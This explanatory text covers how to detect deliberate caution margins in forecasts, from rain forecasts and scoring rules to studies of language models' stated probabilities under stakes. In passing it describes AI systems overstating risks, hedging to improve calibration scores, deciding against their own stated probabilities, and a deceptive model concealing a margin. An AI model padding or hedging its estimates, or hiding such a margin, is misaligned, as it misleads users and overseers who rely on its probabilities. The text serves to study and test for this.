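Some value of α fits any single percentage, so testing whether the workshop is rational means splitting the record by something it knew when it made each forecast. If its forecasts use that information properly, arrivals should stay below them 75% of the time after busy and quiet weeks alike. If the figures are 90% and 60%, no single cost ratio explains both, and the workshop is wasting information. Elliott and colleagues applied their method to budget deficit forecasts by the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, and found that allowing for unequal costs can change whether forecasts pass as rational.

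The method assumes that the true loss function belongs to the chosen family, depends only on the error, and stays the same throughout the record. A workshop that worries more about understaffing in winter could fail the test even if its forecasts are sensible. Later methods let the loss depend on other conditions too, such as the state of the economy.

An irrational forecaster can also pass the test. If the workshop mistakenly overestimates arrivals by the same amount every time, the method may fit a value of α that makes the mistake look like caution. The method finds the costs that would justify the errors, so the tester still has to compare those costs with the actual ones. If understaffing is no more expensive than overstaffing, caution is a poor explanation for the overestimates.

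Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, adapted this approach to language models' choices. Choices depend on beliefs as well as costs, so they asked each model for the probability in a separate session, then fitted the costs that best explained its choices. Across four models, the fitted costs matched 61% to 82% of decisions, while the costs the models reported matched only 24% to 58%. The comparison favours the fitted costs because they were derived from the same decisions, but it still suggests that a model's own account of its caution is weak evidence.

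### The case of the rain forecasts

Weather forecasts provide a real example of overstated risks. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 forecasts by the US broadcaster and website with rainfall records from 42 places over 14 months. When the same-day forecast gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

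Same-day forecasts gave rain an average probability of 23.2%, but it fell in only 18.0% of cases. The comparison may explain part of this gap, because Bickel and Kim left out rain that fell before the forecast, even though the forecast may have covered the whole day. Next-day forecasts avoid this problem and were still 3.4 percentage points too high. The same-day excess was larger from April to September, at 8.6 points, than in the cooler months, at 2.9 points.

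One common explanation is deliberate caution, since people complain when rain surprises them but hardly mind carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Bickel and Kim, who consulted a meteorologist at the company, point instead to the forecasters' editing software. Forecasters changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than changing the probability of rain directly. The software then made the smallest changes to the underlying numbers that fit the new description. Any probability up to 29% counted as a dry forecast, so the software seems to have treated all such probabilities as nearly equivalent.

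The way the error varies across forecasts favours the software explanation. If the forecasters had treated missed rain as a fixed number of times worse than a false alarm, they would have had to multiply the odds of rain by about 4.3 to turn a 5.5% chance into a 20% forecast. With the same multiplier, it would have rained after only 19% of the 50% forecasts, but those forecasts were well calibrated. A company could still have produced this pattern by deliberately raising only low probabilities.

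The company also reported the highest hourly probability within a 12-hour period. This can't explain the excess, because rain at some point in the period is at least as likely as rain in any one hour.

### Scores that reward hedging

A forecaster may also distort its probabilities to get a better score. Seidenfeld (1985) argues in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* that a calibration score over a short run rewards forecasters who hedge by ignoring relevant information and stating the more predictable frequency of a larger group.

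Suppose a system has determined that the chance of a worn bearing is 0.9 in five machines and 0.1 in five others. It can report these chances, or it can hedge by reporting 0.5 for all ten.

| Expected penalty | Honest answers | 0.5 for every machine |
|---|---|---|
| Binned calibration error | 0.118 | 0.065 |
| Average Brier score | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The hedged answers have the smaller calibration error because the number of worn bearings among all ten machines is likely to be close to five, while each group of five is more likely to be far from its expected share. The Brier score penalises the hedge heavily because 0.5 doesn't distinguish the machines that probably have worn bearings from those that probably don't.

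In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart (2022) develop hedging into a general method. Their forecaster chooses each forecast so that its expected track record can only improve, which guarantees calibration.

Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier and logarithmic scores, reward neither hedging nor caution. Training a system only on a proper score therefore does not reward it for adding a margin, so any excess in its estimates is more likely to be an error. The weighted squared error described earlier is not proper, because it rewards overstating the odds.

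### Four tests for a deliberate margin

A tester can learn more by changing the question than by collecting more outcomes. The table shows how three systems that all give a loose wire a probability of 0.30 would answer other questions. The first adds 0.10 to the probability of the fault when a miss is the worse error. The second multiplies the odds by the cost ratio, which is 1.71 unless the question states another. The third adds no margin, and its actual estimate is 0.30, which is mistaken.

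| Question | Added margin | Weighted odds | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is a loose wire? | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| How likely is a sound wire? | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| What is your best estimate for a loose wire, ignoring costs? | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| How likely is a loose wire, if a false alarm costs 1.71 times as much as a miss? | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

Asking for the probability of the complement separates the first system from the other two, but it doesn't prove intent, because a language model that tends to answer "yes" could also give 0.30 and 0.80. Asking for the system's best estimate is more direct, and outcomes can then confirm the answer. If wires are loose in 20% of the machines for which its best estimate is 0.20, the system had an accurate estimate and raised it to 0.30.

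A test that varies the stated harm from an error is harder to pass by accident, because the answer must move in the right direction. The tester should average the signed changes over many cases. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Over 200 cases, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.01, which is small enough to detect a margin of 0.03 most of the time.

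The fourth test compares the gap across cases. Suppose loose wires and loose cover panels are equally common, but only loose wires are dangerous. A cautious system should overstate the probability of a loose wire but not of a loose panel, while a system that tends to overestimate faults in general would overstate both. *OptimismBench* (2026), a test of bias in language models' forecasts, includes outcomes that are good or bad for the people involved. It instructs the model to answer as an outside observer and ignore whether the outcome is desirable. If a system still overstates the probability of bad outcomes under such an instruction, unintended bias becomes a more likely explanation.

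These tests can miss a margin that developers built in during training. If developers rewarded a model for overstating dangers, it may give 0.30 even when asked for its best estimate, and regardless of the stated consequences of error. The model then behaves as if it were mistaken, and only the developers' records can show that they intended the excess. A deceptive model could also conceal a margin.

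### Do stakes change the probabilities that language models state?

A stated probability should depend on the evidence, not on what is at stake. In their study of training for coherent decisions, Yamin and colleagues asked six small Gemma and Qwen models for probabilities with and without payoffs, using 200 cases from 20 subjects, including medicine, finance and equipment failure. The payoffs penalized a miss between one tenth and ten times as heavily as a false alarm. When the models answered without reasoning step by step, their probabilities shifted by 0.16 to 0.24 more than noise would produce. Training them to keep their original probabilities reduced the shift to between 0.02 and 0.12.

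Larger models were steadier in the medical tasks that Yamin, Tang and colleagues used to infer costs. The table gives the typical change (root mean square) when the researchers repeated a prompt and when they added a list of costs to it.

| Model | Same prompt repeated | Costs added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
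| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Neither measure records the direction of the change. The results therefore show that stakes affect the stated probabilities, but not that the models adjust them to avoid the more serious error. A cautious model should raise its estimates when misses are worse and lower them when false alarms are worse, whereas an inconsistent one could move them either way.

In their earlier work on stated beliefs, Yamin and colleagues also told models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error. A model gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, so one that normally adds a margin for caution should drop it. The answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as they did between repeats of the ordinary prompt, while Llama's changed more. This is only weak evidence that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 don't add a margin, because they might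 have ignored the scoring rule.

A tester who wants an unpadded probability is safest asking for it without mentioning costs. For three of the four models in the table, probabilities stated alongside costs were worse summaries of the information behind the models' decisions.

### Hidden margins and explicit thresholds

Small safety margins can add up to a large one when several parts of a system each apply their own. If four successive stages each raise a risk estimate by 25% to be safe, the final figure is 1.25⁴, or about 2.44, times the original. A loose wire with a true probability of 0.20 would be rated 0.49, almost the same as a worn bearing with an unpadded probability of 0.50. A risk of 0.50 that passed through all four stages would come out at 1.22, above the maximum possible probability of 1.

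Caution can instead enter once, at the point of decision. Suppose a missed fault costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1. If the probability of a fault is p, checking the machine has an expected cost of 1 − p and leaving it alone has an expected cost of 9p. These are equal at p = 0.1, so the mechanic should check whenever the probability is above 0.1. In general, the threshold is

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

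This threshold already includes all the caution that the costs justify. If the four hidden margins remain, a true risk of 0.05 appears as 0.122 and the mechanic checks the machine, at an expected cost of 0.95 instead of 0.45 for not checking. In effect, the mechanic checks every machine with a true risk above 0.041. That would be right only if a miss cost 23 times as much as a false alarm, and nobody chose that ratio.

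If a probability is unpadded, users can also apply different thresholds to it. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested this in medical triage, where the model decides whether to send a patient to an emergency department. They started from an earlier finding that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, had referred only 48% of emergencies and about 10% of other cases. GPT-5-mini, the model reported to run the service, ranked patients well by risk. Telling it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies referred by roughly 50%, without increasing unnecessary referrals. Lowering the threshold alone would normally increase them, so the instruction probably also made the model's decisions more consistent with its probabilities.

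Without instructions, the implied cost ratios varied widely between models and reasoning settings. With instructions, most capable models shifted their ratios in the requested direction, but Claude models shifted theirs less than requested at extreme ratios, and some models without reasoning hardly shifted theirs.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), however, reports that models can often state their uncertainty accurately but fail to act on it, even when errors carry severe penalties. In the study of six small models, between a quarter and a half of decisions made without step-by-step reasoning contradicted the probability in the same answer.

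A tester can check whether a model applies a threshold by stating the threshold in several ways. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses three equivalent instructions: act above a probability of 33%, count a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet at odds of 2 to 1. A model that understands the rule should make the same choices under all three. If it doesn't, ordinary software can apply the threshold to the model's stated probability instead, but this loses any information that the model uses in its choices and leaves out of that probability.
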